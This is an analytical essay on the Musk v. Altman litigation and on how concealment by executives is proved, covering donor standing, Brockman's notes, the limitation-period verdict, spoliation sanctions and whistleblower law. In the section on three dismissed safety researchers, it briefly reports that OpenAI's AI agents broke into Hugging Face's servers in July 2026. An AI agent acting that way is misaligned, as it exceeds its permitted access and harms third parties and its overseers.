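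Musk's lawyers said that dropping the fraud claims would streamline the case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Elon Musk drops fraud claims v. Sam Altman, OpenAI* (2026) points out that the claims had also lost much of their value. Musk had stopped asking for compensation for himself and wanted any money to go to the OpenAI nonprofit, and without compensation he could not get punitive damages either. Dropping the claims made the trial less informative about candour, because the jury no longer had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had lied to Musk.

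### A donor's right to sue

OpenAI argued that no donor could enforce a charitable trust. The Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a 1959 summary of the law, supported this view. It excluded the settlor (the person who creates a trust) from those who may sue over a charitable one. The third edition, in 2012, included settlors. California's courts had already moved in that direction. In L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation (2005), an appeals court let a donor sue over a gift for a professorship in heart and chest surgery because the university had accepted the money without hiring anyone qualified. In her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers followed these authorities and held that Musk could sue.

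Musk made some of his donations through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which take legal ownership of a donation and then pass it to a charity that the donor recommends. OpenAI also argued that he had given up any interest in this money once it entered the funds. The judge replied that Musk was suing the charity that received the money, not the funds, and that the funds had sent it where he advised. She thought ruling otherwise would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

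The judge rejected a third argument, that a Delaware nonprofit falls outside California's rules on who may enforce a charitable trust. OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and did most of its work there. Her ruling concerned only the right to sue, so it did not settle which state's law governs the duties of OpenAI's directors.

### The evidence at three stages

Musk first asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit before the trial. To get one, he had to show that he would probably win and that waiting would cause irreparable harm. He relied mainly on emails, because he and OpenAI had never signed a gift agreement. In June 2015, for example, Altman proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk answered, "Agree on all."

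In its *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), the court called the emails "highly suggestive" but considered Musk's chance of success "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. The judge nevertheless wrote that using tax-subsidised donations to turn a nonprofit into a for-profit would cause serious and irreparable harm, and she offered an early trial.

In January 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. She had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk, and could rule for OpenAI only if there was no genuine dispute about an important fact. The 2017 emails had not been enough to win Musk an injunction, but under this standard they helped him reach a jury. He also had new evidence from the defendants' files, including Brockman's private notes and Microsoft's internal messages. The judge dismissed two of his claims against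 Microsoft and let the others continue, without finding that anyone had deceived him.

At the trial, which began on 27 April 2026, Musk had to prove his account of the facts. Lawyers could now question witnesses about the documents they had written or received. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that nobody had produced a "smoking-gun document", and quoted the judge as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

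### What Altman and Brockman told Musk in 2017

In September 2017, the founders were arguing about OpenAI's legal form. On 20 September, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others had made "a firm commitment to stay", and that they should either continue the nonprofit or leave and start something else. Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word through Zilis that he also wanted to continue with the nonprofit. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

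The emails prove that Altman and Brockman both reassured Musk after he had made his support conditional, but they do not clearly prove a permanent promise. Altman described his attitude at the time, and a promise to try one's best allows for failure. Both men may also have meant what they wrote and changed their minds as the cost of computing rose. Under California law, a broken promise is fraudulent only if the person never intended to keep it, so the fraud claims would have depended on what they intended in late 2017 and early 2018.

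The assurances also came after Musk had made most of his donations. He stopped his quarterly payments of $5 million in 2017, and after leaving the board he contributed just under $10 million, for office space. Even if the assurances were false, Musk cannot have given most of the $38 million in reliance on them. The judge considered this relevant to the amount of damages and to the limitation period, but not to whether the assurances could count as fraud.

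### Brockman's private notes

Brockman kept electronic notes that Musk's lawyers called a diary. On 6 November 2017 he and Sutskever discussed OpenAI's future, and he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a social purpose, and that they wanted Musk out. In the most damaging passage, about what they could tell Musk, he wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and then "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Brockman expected Musk's story to "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

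The notes show that Brockman wanted a for-profit company while Musk was hearing that the nonprofit would continue, and that Brockman saw the problem with this. They are good evidence of his thinking because he was not writing for an audience.

Brockman's notes can still be read more innocently. When he wrote that he could not claim to be committed, he may have been deciding not to make the claim. His remark about a lie was conditional, and the condition was not met, since OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary 16 months later and kept it under the nonprofit's control. He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that he was talking himself out of a bad idea, although a few days later, in notes on "our plan", he described "making the billions" as attractive.

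In January the judge held that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". Her explanation left out the words "three months later", and without them any statement of commitment would itself have been the lie. She was entitled to read the notes that way because Musk got the benefit of the doubt at that stage, but a jury could have given the omitted words more weight.

The assurance of January 2018 is hard to reconcile with the innocent reading. By then Brockman had written that he could not claim to be committed, yet he told Musk that OpenAI would do its best to stay a nonprofit because the moral high ground was its biggest tool. That statement may have been true and carefully worded, but it left out what he and Sutskever wanted. It is much weaker evidence against Altman, who did not write the notes, which record little about his intentions.

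### The 2018 term sheet and the 2019 announcement

On 31 August 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet summarising the proposed terms for the subsidiary that became OpenAI LP. Musk did not reply. The document weakens any claim that Altman hid the for-profit plan, because he sent it more than six months before announcing the subsidiary.

Sending a document does not prove that the recipient read or understood it, and the terms of a draft can change. But Musk had co-founded OpenAI, was still paying for its offices, and had argued about this subject a year earlier. If he did not know the term sheet's contents because he ignored it, that would not show that Altman had concealed them.

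Altman wrote again on 6 March 2019 with a draft of the public announcement, which described a "capped-profit" company. He told Musk that all the investors understood "they should never expect a profit". Musk did not answer that message either, but on 11 March, after press coverage of OpenAI LP, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm of OpenAI". The request proves that Musk knew about the for-profit arm by then, more than five years before he sued.

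The 2019 message is still Musk's best example of a half-truth. Altman may only have meant the normal warning that investors should be prepared to lose their money. But a donor could take it to mean that the investors were close to being donors themselves, when in fact the profit cap allowed investors and staff to receive more than $250 billion.

### What Microsoft knew

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture in AI hardware and related services. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that the donors had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

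The email shows that a senior Microsoft executive saw a possible conflict between the donors' wishes and OpenAI's plans before Microsoft had invested anything. But Scott was asking a question and guessing at the answer. He did not know what Musk had been promised, and the plan he was discussing differed from the one OpenAI carried out in 2019. He may have assumed that OpenAI would talk to its donors, as Altman did when he sent Musk the term sheet that August.

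Musk's claim against Microsoft required proof of actual knowledge, as Delaware's rule for buyers does. In California, this means knowledge of the specific wrong, though a court can infer it from circumstances. Besides Scott's email, Musk had notes of an October 2020 Microsoft meeting at which someone said "we are effectively owning", apparently referring to OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company needed to think through Musk's perspective on "closed openai".

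The judge decided in January that this was enough for a trial. Microsoft could reply that OpenAI had assured it in the 2019, 2021 and 2023 agreements that the deals broke no obligation to anyone else. It could also point out that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with Musk. The assurances make an innocent explanation more plausible, but they came from OpenAI, whose own conduct was in question.

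### Musk's own plans for a for-profit OpenAI

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk did not object to a for-profit company as long as he controlled it. He had proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". In March 2025 the judge thought the case could go either way, partly because of evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. In February 2025, six months after suing, he had also led a group of buyers that offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets.

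Musk's lawyers had tried to keep evidence about the bid and xAI out of the trial. In a pretrial ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and possible financial incentives were in dispute. During his cross-examination on 30 April, his lawyers failed to object to a document, which opened the way to wide-ranging questions about the bid, according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*.

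This evidence weakens the idea that Musk always regarded a for-profit structure as a betrayal. It also makes him look less like a deceived donor and more like the competitor OpenAI's lawyers described. But it does not refute his legal claim, because a donor can prefer one arrangement, lose the argument, and then give money on the condition that the charity keeps a different one. The January order records that Musk insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", and the promises he relied on came after the founders failed to agree on an alternative.

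The Tesla proposal was more useful to OpenAI's argument about timing. Musk had taken part in debates about how OpenAI could become a business, so he was better placed than most donors to understand a term sheet for a for-profit subsidiary.

### The timing defence

The limitation period was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk made his last payment to OpenAI in September 2020, nearly four years before he sued, so both claims would have been too late if the periods had started then.

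Musk relied on the discovery rule, under which the limitations period starts only when the claimant knows, or should have found out, the relevant facts. The rule protects people from losing a claim because the wrongdoer hid the facts, unless they had good reason to investigate and failed to do so.

Counting back from the filing dates gives a cutoff for each claim. A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known before its cutoff that he could sue.

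| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk the draft term sheet |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and comments publicly on Microsoft's influence |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion |
| 5 August 2021 | Cutoff for the charitable trust claim |
| 14 November 2021 | Cutoff for the claim against Microsoft |
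| 5 August 2022 | Cutoff for the unjust enrichment claim |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues Altman, Brockman and OpenAI |
| 14 November 2024 | Musk adds Microsoft to the lawsuit |

Musk's public comment of September 2020 was the simplest evidence for the defence. After reports that Microsoft had obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, Musk wrote that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". If the limitation periods began then, he sued OpenAI 10 or 11 months too late for the trust claim and almost two years too late for unjust enrichment, and he sued Microsoft about 14 months too late. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, brought up the comment repeatedly during the trial.

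Musk responded that the serious breach came later. He testified that Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 had not troubled him, but that the defendants "stole the charity" with the 2023 deal. Molo, his lead lawyer, called that deal a "horse of a different color" in his closing argument. It was much larger than the earlier investments and gave Microsoft wider rights to OpenAI's technology and more of its profits.

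This answer combines two arguments with different consequences. If the 2023 deal was a new breach, Musk could not have sued over it earlier, and what he knew in 2020 would matter much less. If it only revealed how far an earlier breach had gone, the jury had to ask whether he should have discovered that breach sooner. Musk's testimony leaned towards the second argument. The Ringer (2026) reports that he described slowly realising what was happening in three "phases", the last starting around 2022, and that this account seemed to make little impression on the jury.

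In January the judge had found real disputes about when Musk discovered both the alleged fraud and the grounds for his unjust enrichment claim. She held that the term sheet, the draft announcement and the news of Microsoft's first investment did not settle the question. The jury saw the same kind of evidence and decided the timing question against him. The decisions are consistent because in January OpenAI had to show that no reasonable jury could side with Musk on timing.

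### How disclosure affected both sides' arguments

The documents that supported OpenAI's timing defence also helped it answer the accusation of concealment. If Altman told Musk about the for-profit plan in 2018, he did not hide it, and Musk could have sued years earlier. Musk therefore needed to show that OpenAI had reassured him without telling him enough to put him on notice.

The January order gives Musk some support. It states that no evidence suggested Altman had told Musk the specifics of the profit cap, or that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" its assets out of the nonprofit. These facts mattered because a donor who hears that a charity has created a subsidiary to raise money may assume that the charity still has its researchers and technology. Musk argued that the public announcements were "bare bones" and the cap was "illusory".

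But the discovery rule does not let a claimant wait for every detail. OpenAI publicly announced in March 2019 that first-round investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so Musk could have seen that the cap was high even if he did not know the total. He could also have asked Altman, who had twice sent him documents. According to the order, people close to Musk also received information about OpenAI's plans.

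The asset transfer is the better argument for Musk, because a donor could not easily have learned about it from outside. But he said he had given money on two conditions, openness and nonprofit status, and by September 2020 he had publicly complained that OpenAI was no longer open and that a for-profit company had captured it. Those complaints came close to describing the alleged breach, though he may not have known how it had happened.

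Musk also testified before the trial that he had begun to suspect in 2017 that he "was being swindled". This made it harder to show, for the fraud claims, that he had relied on the assurances, and it suggested that the limitations period had started early. He replied that Altman and Brockman had then reassured him. The judge thought a jury could accept this, since he kept paying for OpenAI's offices until 2020.

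The defendants had a less serious problem of their own, because they argued both that Musk never had any valid claims and that he should have recognised his claims years earlier. Piedmont Exedra described the combination as delicate but not completely contradictory. The defendants could argue that nothing wrong happened in 2019 and that, if something did, Musk knew about it then.

The Microsoft meeting notes were also risky evidence for Musk. They suggested that Nadella knew Musk objected to a closed OpenAI, which was useful to Musk. But the meeting took place in October 2020, a month after Musk's public comment, which may have prompted the discussion. The more clearly the notes showed that Microsoft understood his objection then, the harder it became for Musk to argue that he had discovered the problem only in 2023.

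An executive can benefit from telling a donor part of the truth, because under the discovery rule an incomplete disclosure may start the limitations period if it would lead a reasonable person to ask questions.

### The verdict and the questions it left open

The jury was advisory, so the judge did not have to follow its verdict. She had planned a single trial, but in April the parties agreed to try liability first and leave any remedies for a second phase. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reports that the verdict form began with the limitation period, so a finding that the claims were late could make the remaining questions unnecessary.

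On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought his charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims too late. The claim against Microsoft then failed because it depended on the breach of trust, as Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* explains. Judge Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. According to The Decoder (2026), she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the verdict.

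The verdict means that, before the cutoff dates, Musk knew or with reasonable diligence should have known that he could sue. It does not show which the jurors believed. They may have thought he understood everything by 2020, or that he had failed to ask obvious questions.

The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached it or unfairly enriched themselves, or whether Microsoft knew of any breach. The judge stopped the second phase, already under way, in which Musk wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion. Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board and undo the company's for-profit structure.

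Both sides have overstated the result. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had certainly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity" and that the only question was when, but no court has found that they did. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, dismissed the case as the work of a competitor who had not got his way, but the jury did not find that either.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Molo said he would ask the judge to allow the appeal before she resolved the rest of the lawsuit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (26 November 2026) mentions Musk's defeat in May but not an appeal, so it is unclear whether he has filed one.

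An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts usually defer to findings of fact, and the judge had treated the date when Musk discovered the alleged breach as a question of fact. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, such as a wrong jury instruction about the 2023 deal. Even if he won the appeal, he would probably need another trial to prove the breach, and OpenAI could again contest his right to sue as a donor.

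Musk's remaining claims in California are mostly about competition. In July 2026 the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate them, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Two of Musk's companies have also sued OpenAI in Texas, alleging that it conspired with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September, and 凤凰网 reports that a jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027.

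## Why withheld information is hard to prove

Musk obtained Brockman's private notes because he had sued and the court had let his case go forward. Most people who suspect that an executive misled a board never reach that stage of a lawsuit. They may have no right to sue, or a court may dismiss their case before they see the documents that would support it.

### Who may sue

When an executive misleads a company's board, the claim usually belongs to the company, and its directors decide whether to pursue it. They may be reluctant because a lawsuit would publicise their own mistake. Shareholders can then bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. They must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. The McDonald's case ended because the shareholders had not met this requirement. Shareholders can sue in their own right if they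 lost money themselves, as Mindbody's did when they received too little in the sale to Vista.

A derivative suit can take years. Oracle's shareholders sued in May 2017 over the purchase of NetSuite, in which Larry Ellison had a personal interest. A year later, according to Richards, Layton & Finger, Oracle's board formed a special litigation committee, a group of directors who decide whether a company should drop such a suit, take it over or leave it to the shareholders. The committee left it to the shareholders, who lost after a ten-day trial and again on appeal in 2025.

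At a charity, the state attorney general largely takes the shareholders' place. Directors and some donors, including Musk, can sometimes sue too. Employees and members of the public usually cannot, even if an unsafe product would harm them.

OpenAI's structure complicates lawsuits over withheld information. An employee who owns shares in OpenAI Group could sue as a shareholder over harm to the Group, but not over harm to the Foundation. The Foundation is also a shareholder, so it could sue if executives misled the Group's board. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, so they would have to decide whether to sue over having been deceived themselves.

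### What shareholders can inspect

A complaint must contain specific facts, so a shareholder who has only suspicions will probably lose before discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Section 220 of the Delaware Code helps by letting shareholders inspect some company records before they sue.

Until March 2025 the section did not define the "books and records" it covered, and the courts worked out the limits case by case. Shareholders had to state their purpose under oath. In recent years they had often demanded emails and text messages as well as formal documents. Richards, Layton & Finger, a law firm that advises many Delaware companies, describes these demands as increasingly costly and slow to answer.

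The 2025 amendment replaced this open-ended right with a fixed list. It includes the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, three years of financial statements, and directors' and officers' independence questionnaires. It also includes materials the board received in connection with its decisions, which may be the most useful documents on the list. If the papers for a vote on a chip contract omit the chief executive's 30% stake in the supplier, the executive will need other evidence of having told the directors.

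Directors and officers typically list their jobs, investments and family ties in an independence questionnaire. If an executive left out a tie to a supplier, the form is written evidence of the omission, which nobody can blame on a colleague's poor memory. If the form does list the tie, it proves only that someone at the company received the information, possibly a lawyer who filed the form without showing it to the directors who voted.

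A shareholder who wants to see emails or texts before suing must now show a compelling need. The shareholder must also prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil one, that the records are necessary and essential. This is difficult when the emails are the best evidence of concealment. Mindbody's minutes, for example, could not have revealed Stollmeyer's tips to Vista, because the directors did not know about them.

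There is a useful exception for companies that keep poor records. If a company has no minutes of a board meeting, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, which might include emails. A listed company without independence questionnaires also risks such an order, but a private company does not.

Directors may inspect any company record for a purpose reasonably related to their position, so a director who becomes suspicious can ask for emails that a shareholder would struggle to get. A charity's donors and beneficiaries have no inspection right like the one section 220 gives shareholders, because they own no shares. They can read the charity's public tax filings, but otherwise they depend on the attorney general, leaks, or a donor whose case reaches discovery.

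### Thin minutes and oral briefings

In May 2017 the drug maker Sanofi told two directors of Bioverativ, a biotechnology company, that it was interested in buying the company for $90 a share. The stock closed that day at $54.86. One of the two directors, Alexander Denner, ran the hedge fund Sarissa Capital, which within days bought about a million Bioverativ shares. A shareholder later accused him of insider trading.

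Vice Chancellor Laster's *Opinion Imposing Sanctions for Failure to Preserve Electronically Stored Information* (2024) describes how little the board's records contained. Pretrial evidence indicated that the other director, Brian Posner, had told the board about Sanofi's interest but not the price. No document from the time shows the directors considering the offer, and they did not vote on a response. All the directors remembered the approach, but only Denner and Posner recalled knowing the price.

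A director who does not recall being told something may have been told and forgotten. A director is less likely to forget a price 64% above the market, but the claimant would still want a document to support the director's recollection. The lack of any record that the director was told can also be evidence, and its strength depends on how carefully the board keeps minutes.

The more reliably a board records disclosures, the more strongly a missing entry in its minutes suggests that none was made. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge initially thinks an executive is equally likely to have disclosed a stake or kept quiet, and the minutes don't mention it. If the board records 80% of disclosures, the entry would be missing 20% of the time after a disclosure and always missing if the executive kept quiet, so the odds become 5 to 1 against disclosure. If the board records only 30% of disclosures,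 the entry would be missing 70% of the time even after a disclosure, so the odds are only about 1.4 to 1.

| Judge's view before reading the minutes | Chance the executive kept quiet, if the board records 80% | If it records 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and silence equally likely | 83% | 59% |
| Disclosure three times as likely as silence | 63% | 32% |

The second row shows why an executive with a good record of disclosing other interests can still be believed when poorly kept minutes don't mention a disclosure. A claimant could estimate the recording rate by checking what share of the disclosures proved by emails appear in the minutes. That estimate would be too high for an executive who claims to have told the directors over dinner, because minutes are least likely to include informal disclosures.

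### Investigations that outsiders cannot read

The lawyers a board hires to investigate an executive may produce the best account of what happened, but a claimant often can't get it. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit.

In the Oracle case, the special litigation committee's lawyers had interviewed witnesses, summarised the evidence in a presentation and drafted reports. The shareholders asked for all of this material, and the Delaware Supreme Court agreed that they could not have it, partly because they had not shown a substantial need. The shareholders did receive the documents the committee had relied on.

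Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a claimant can still request the original emails and question the same witnesses, though perhaps years later, when they remember less. Anyone suing over Altman's dismissal would probably face a privilege claim over WilmerHale's review, but could argue that OpenAI gave up some of the protection by publishing a summary.

Sometimes a document stays out of a case because the other side didn't ask for it. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Molo complained that Musk's side had never received the memo about Brockman. Sutskever's lawyer replied that Musk's team had known about the memo and had not requested it.

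### Deleted messages and adverse inferences

An adverse inference is a court's assumption that lost or destroyed evidence would have hurt the party responsible for the loss. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, a claimant who wants one over electronic messages must show that:

- the other side had a duty to preserve them;
- they are lost and no other source can replace them;
- the other side failed to take reasonable steps to keep them;
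- the loss harmed the claimant's case;
- the other side acted recklessly or meant to keep the evidence out of the lawsuit.

Federal courts, including the one that heard Musk v. Altman, require intent for an adverse inference, so recklessness is not enough there.

Denner had received three notices telling him to preserve messages, but all his texts from before October 2021 were gone. He thought he had lost them when he upgraded his iPhone, which he did soon after the shareholder requested documents. Sarissa's general counsel was also missing texts. He blamed a repair after he dropped his phone in a swimming pool, but his texts from the days after the repair were missing too. Neither man mentioned losing photographs or contacts. Sarissa said its policy forbade texting for business, but two other Bioverativ directors produced 45 texts involving Denner.

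Laster found that the defendants had been at least reckless. He ruled that at trial he would presume that Sarissa had traded because of Sanofi's confidential approach, and that this trading had damaged the sale process. The defendants could rebut these presumptions only with clear and convincing evidence, and they had to pay the shareholder's costs of pursuing the missing texts. The ruling made the shareholder's case much easier to prove, but Laster did not find that Denner had traded on inside information.

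In a more recent case, shareholders of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) alleged that Vince McMahon, who controlled the company, steered a 2023 merger to a company run by a friend in return for a senior role and help with a federal investigation into allegations of sexual misconduct. In June 2022 WWE had told McMahon and other executives to preserve messages about the misconduct allegations. Laster (2026) recounts in *Memorandum Opinion Imposing Sanctions for Spoliation* that several of them then set chats on the messaging app Signal to delete within hours. Nick Khan, WWE's co-chief executive, changed the setting on one chat with McMahon on the day the Justice Department asked the company for information.

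Because nobody can prove what a lost message said, the claimant only has to explain plausibly why it could have mattered. The other side must then show that the loss did no harm. McMahon's lawyers pointed out that the investors had received 22,000 other messages. But the changes to the deletion settings coincided with important events in the deal, and the judge thought the lost chats would probably have been candid.

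He decided to presume several facts, including that McMahon had chosen his buyer before WWE began its formal review and that promises about his own future had influenced him (Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and Hoschander, *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*). The parties settled the day before the trial was due to start (Bloomberg Government, *McMahon, WWE Reach Deal With Investors to End UFC Merger Suit*, 2026), so the defendants never tried to rebut the presumptions.

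The duty to preserve messages starts only when someone expects a lawsuit or reasonably should. In the WWE case, the judge found that the duty to preserve messages about the sale began in August 2022, almost five months before WWE sent a notice covering the sale, because mergers so often lead to lawsuits. Executives restructuring an AI lab while two attorneys general review the plan would have at least as much warning of a lawsuit. But if a lab's messages are deleted automatically before anyone could foresee a dispute, a court will usually draw no adverse inference.

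Musk himself faced this problem when Twitter sued him in 2022 to make him complete his purchase of the company. Business Law Today's *Litigation Risks in Delaware for Failing to Preserve Messaging Data* reports that the court thought Signal's automatic deletion had probably removed relevant messages. The court said "some remedy is appropriate" if this happened while Musk had a duty to keep them, but the case ended before the court chose a remedy.

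Claimants have to preserve evidence too. In the 2025 Delaware case Infab v. Cusick, the company that sued had failed to keep its people's texts, according to American Inns of Court's *A Cautionary Tale About Deleting Text Messages*. A board that uses disappearing messages to plan a chief executive's dismissal could weaken its position in a later lawsuit.

### Intent, effect and loss

Proof that directors lacked a fact does not show that an executive hid it, because the executive may have carelessly failed to mention it. The difference can decide the case. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company's charter include a clause excusing directors and officers from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit. The clause does not protect officers when the company sues or shareholders sue on its behalf. Senate Bill 21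 gave controllers similar protection without requiring a charter clause.

Suppose a chief financial officer forgets to tell the board about a side agreement with a buyer, and shareholders receive too little in the merger. If the company's charter protects officers from damages for carelessness and the shareholders sue in their own right, they will probably recover nothing from the officer. That protection doesn't apply if the officer hid the agreement to get a job with the buyer, so the shareholders need evidence of motive as well as of the omission.

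Evidence that someone withheld information is often ambiguous. Before Sarissa began buying Bioverativ shares, its general counsel asked Bioverativ's general counsel whether she knew of any confidential information that should stop the fund from trading. She said no, because she had not heard of Sanofi's offer and he did not mention it. If he knew about the offer, he had obtained a reassuring answer from someone who could not give an accurate one, but if Denner had told him nothing, he was making a routine check. Texts between him and Denner might have shown whether he knew.

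The claimant must also connect the silence to the board's decision. Oracle's shareholders accused Ellison and Safra Catz, one of the company's chief executives, of fraud on the board for failing to disclose facts about NetSuite's value and their contacts with it. The trial court used a five-factor test and found that neither had deceived the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that finding but said the test was unnecessary. Courts can instead ask whether someone with a conflict of interest breached the duty of loyalty by withholding information from the board or otherwise misleading it.

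Directors' testimony about whether a fact would have changed their vote is hard to rely on, because they may say no to defend their decision or yes to shift the blame. A board's past behaviour is better evidence. If it once replaced a negotiator who disclosed a similar conflict of interest, it would probably have done the same this time had it known.

Even when deception is proved, the loss may be uncertain. Bioverativ agreed to sell for $105 a share, although its managers and financial advisers had valued it at more than $150. That valuation was an estimate, not an offer, so it does not by itself prove that shareholders lost the difference. A court would want evidence that a buyer would have paid more or that the company would have done better on its own.

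### Insiders as witnesses

People who worked with an executive can fill gaps in the documents, but many have reasons to favour one side. At Sutskever's deposition, Molo asked how much his OpenAI shares were worth, arguing that the amount was relevant to his possible bias. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to give a figure, and Sutskever said only that the value had increased since he left OpenAI. The amount came out at the trial months later.

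In the same deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's ties to Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the board discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and that he recalled Toner as the most supportive director. He did not know which side had proposed the merger, and the talks ended quickly. Jurors who heard this testimony might suspect Toner of favouring a competitor, but it has little bearing on whether anyone told her about ChatGPT before its launch.

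The hearsay rule also generally bars a witness from repeating in court what someone said elsewhere to prove that it was true. An exception covers a party's own statements, so Murati could tell the jury what Altman had said to her. If Sutskever repeated her account of that conversation, the rule would normally exclude it as proof of what Altman said. His memo could still help show why the directors acted. A board isn't bound by the rule and can dismiss an executive on second-hand reports.

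Confidentiality agreements discourage insiders from coming forward. A former employee can generally testify when a court orders it, but may fear a lawsuit for talking informally to a shareholder's lawyer or a journalist, so the claimant may never learn that this person is worth questioning.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at AI developers. Their employers may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or a colleague with power to investigate, if they reasonably believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Reporting a chief executive's undisclosed shares in a supplier would not normally be protected under SB 53, though California's general whistleblower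 law might protect someone who reported them as a suspected crime or breach of the law.

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A developer need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Safety concerns can therefore reach the board even if the chief executive wants to withhold them.

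### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on AI safety. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what the three had done.

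The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

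Both accounts may be partly true. Korbak could have had permission to speak to METR and still have shared something it did not cover. Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has legitimate security reasons to protect. The wording of OpenAI's policy, the terms of METR's access and the messages would do much to settle the matter.

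The law probably offers the researchers little help. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, said California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside safety organisations and doubted that one should. His point is more persuasive when an employee chooses an outside group without permission than when the company has invited an evaluator in, since answering that evaluator's questions may be part of the employee's job.

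The dismissals could make concealment harder to prove in future, although nothing published about them shows that anyone misled OpenAI's board. The researchers feared that the company's handling of their case had already discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, and employees who are unsure what they may tell an invited investigator have good reason to say less.

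## What regulators and investors can require executives to disclose

State attorneys general, Congress, investors and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, can all obtain information about executives' conflicts of interest without suing, but their powers differ greatly. California's attorney general gets 21 days' warning before OpenAI's nonprofit agrees to give up control of the business, but none before OpenAI signs a contract with a company its chief executive partly owns. A share prospectus may have to describe such a contract, but possibly years after it was signed.

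### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalisation in return for a set of commitments, of which critics count 20. California recorded them in a memorandum with OpenAI and Delaware in a Statement of No Objection, and the two documents largely match.

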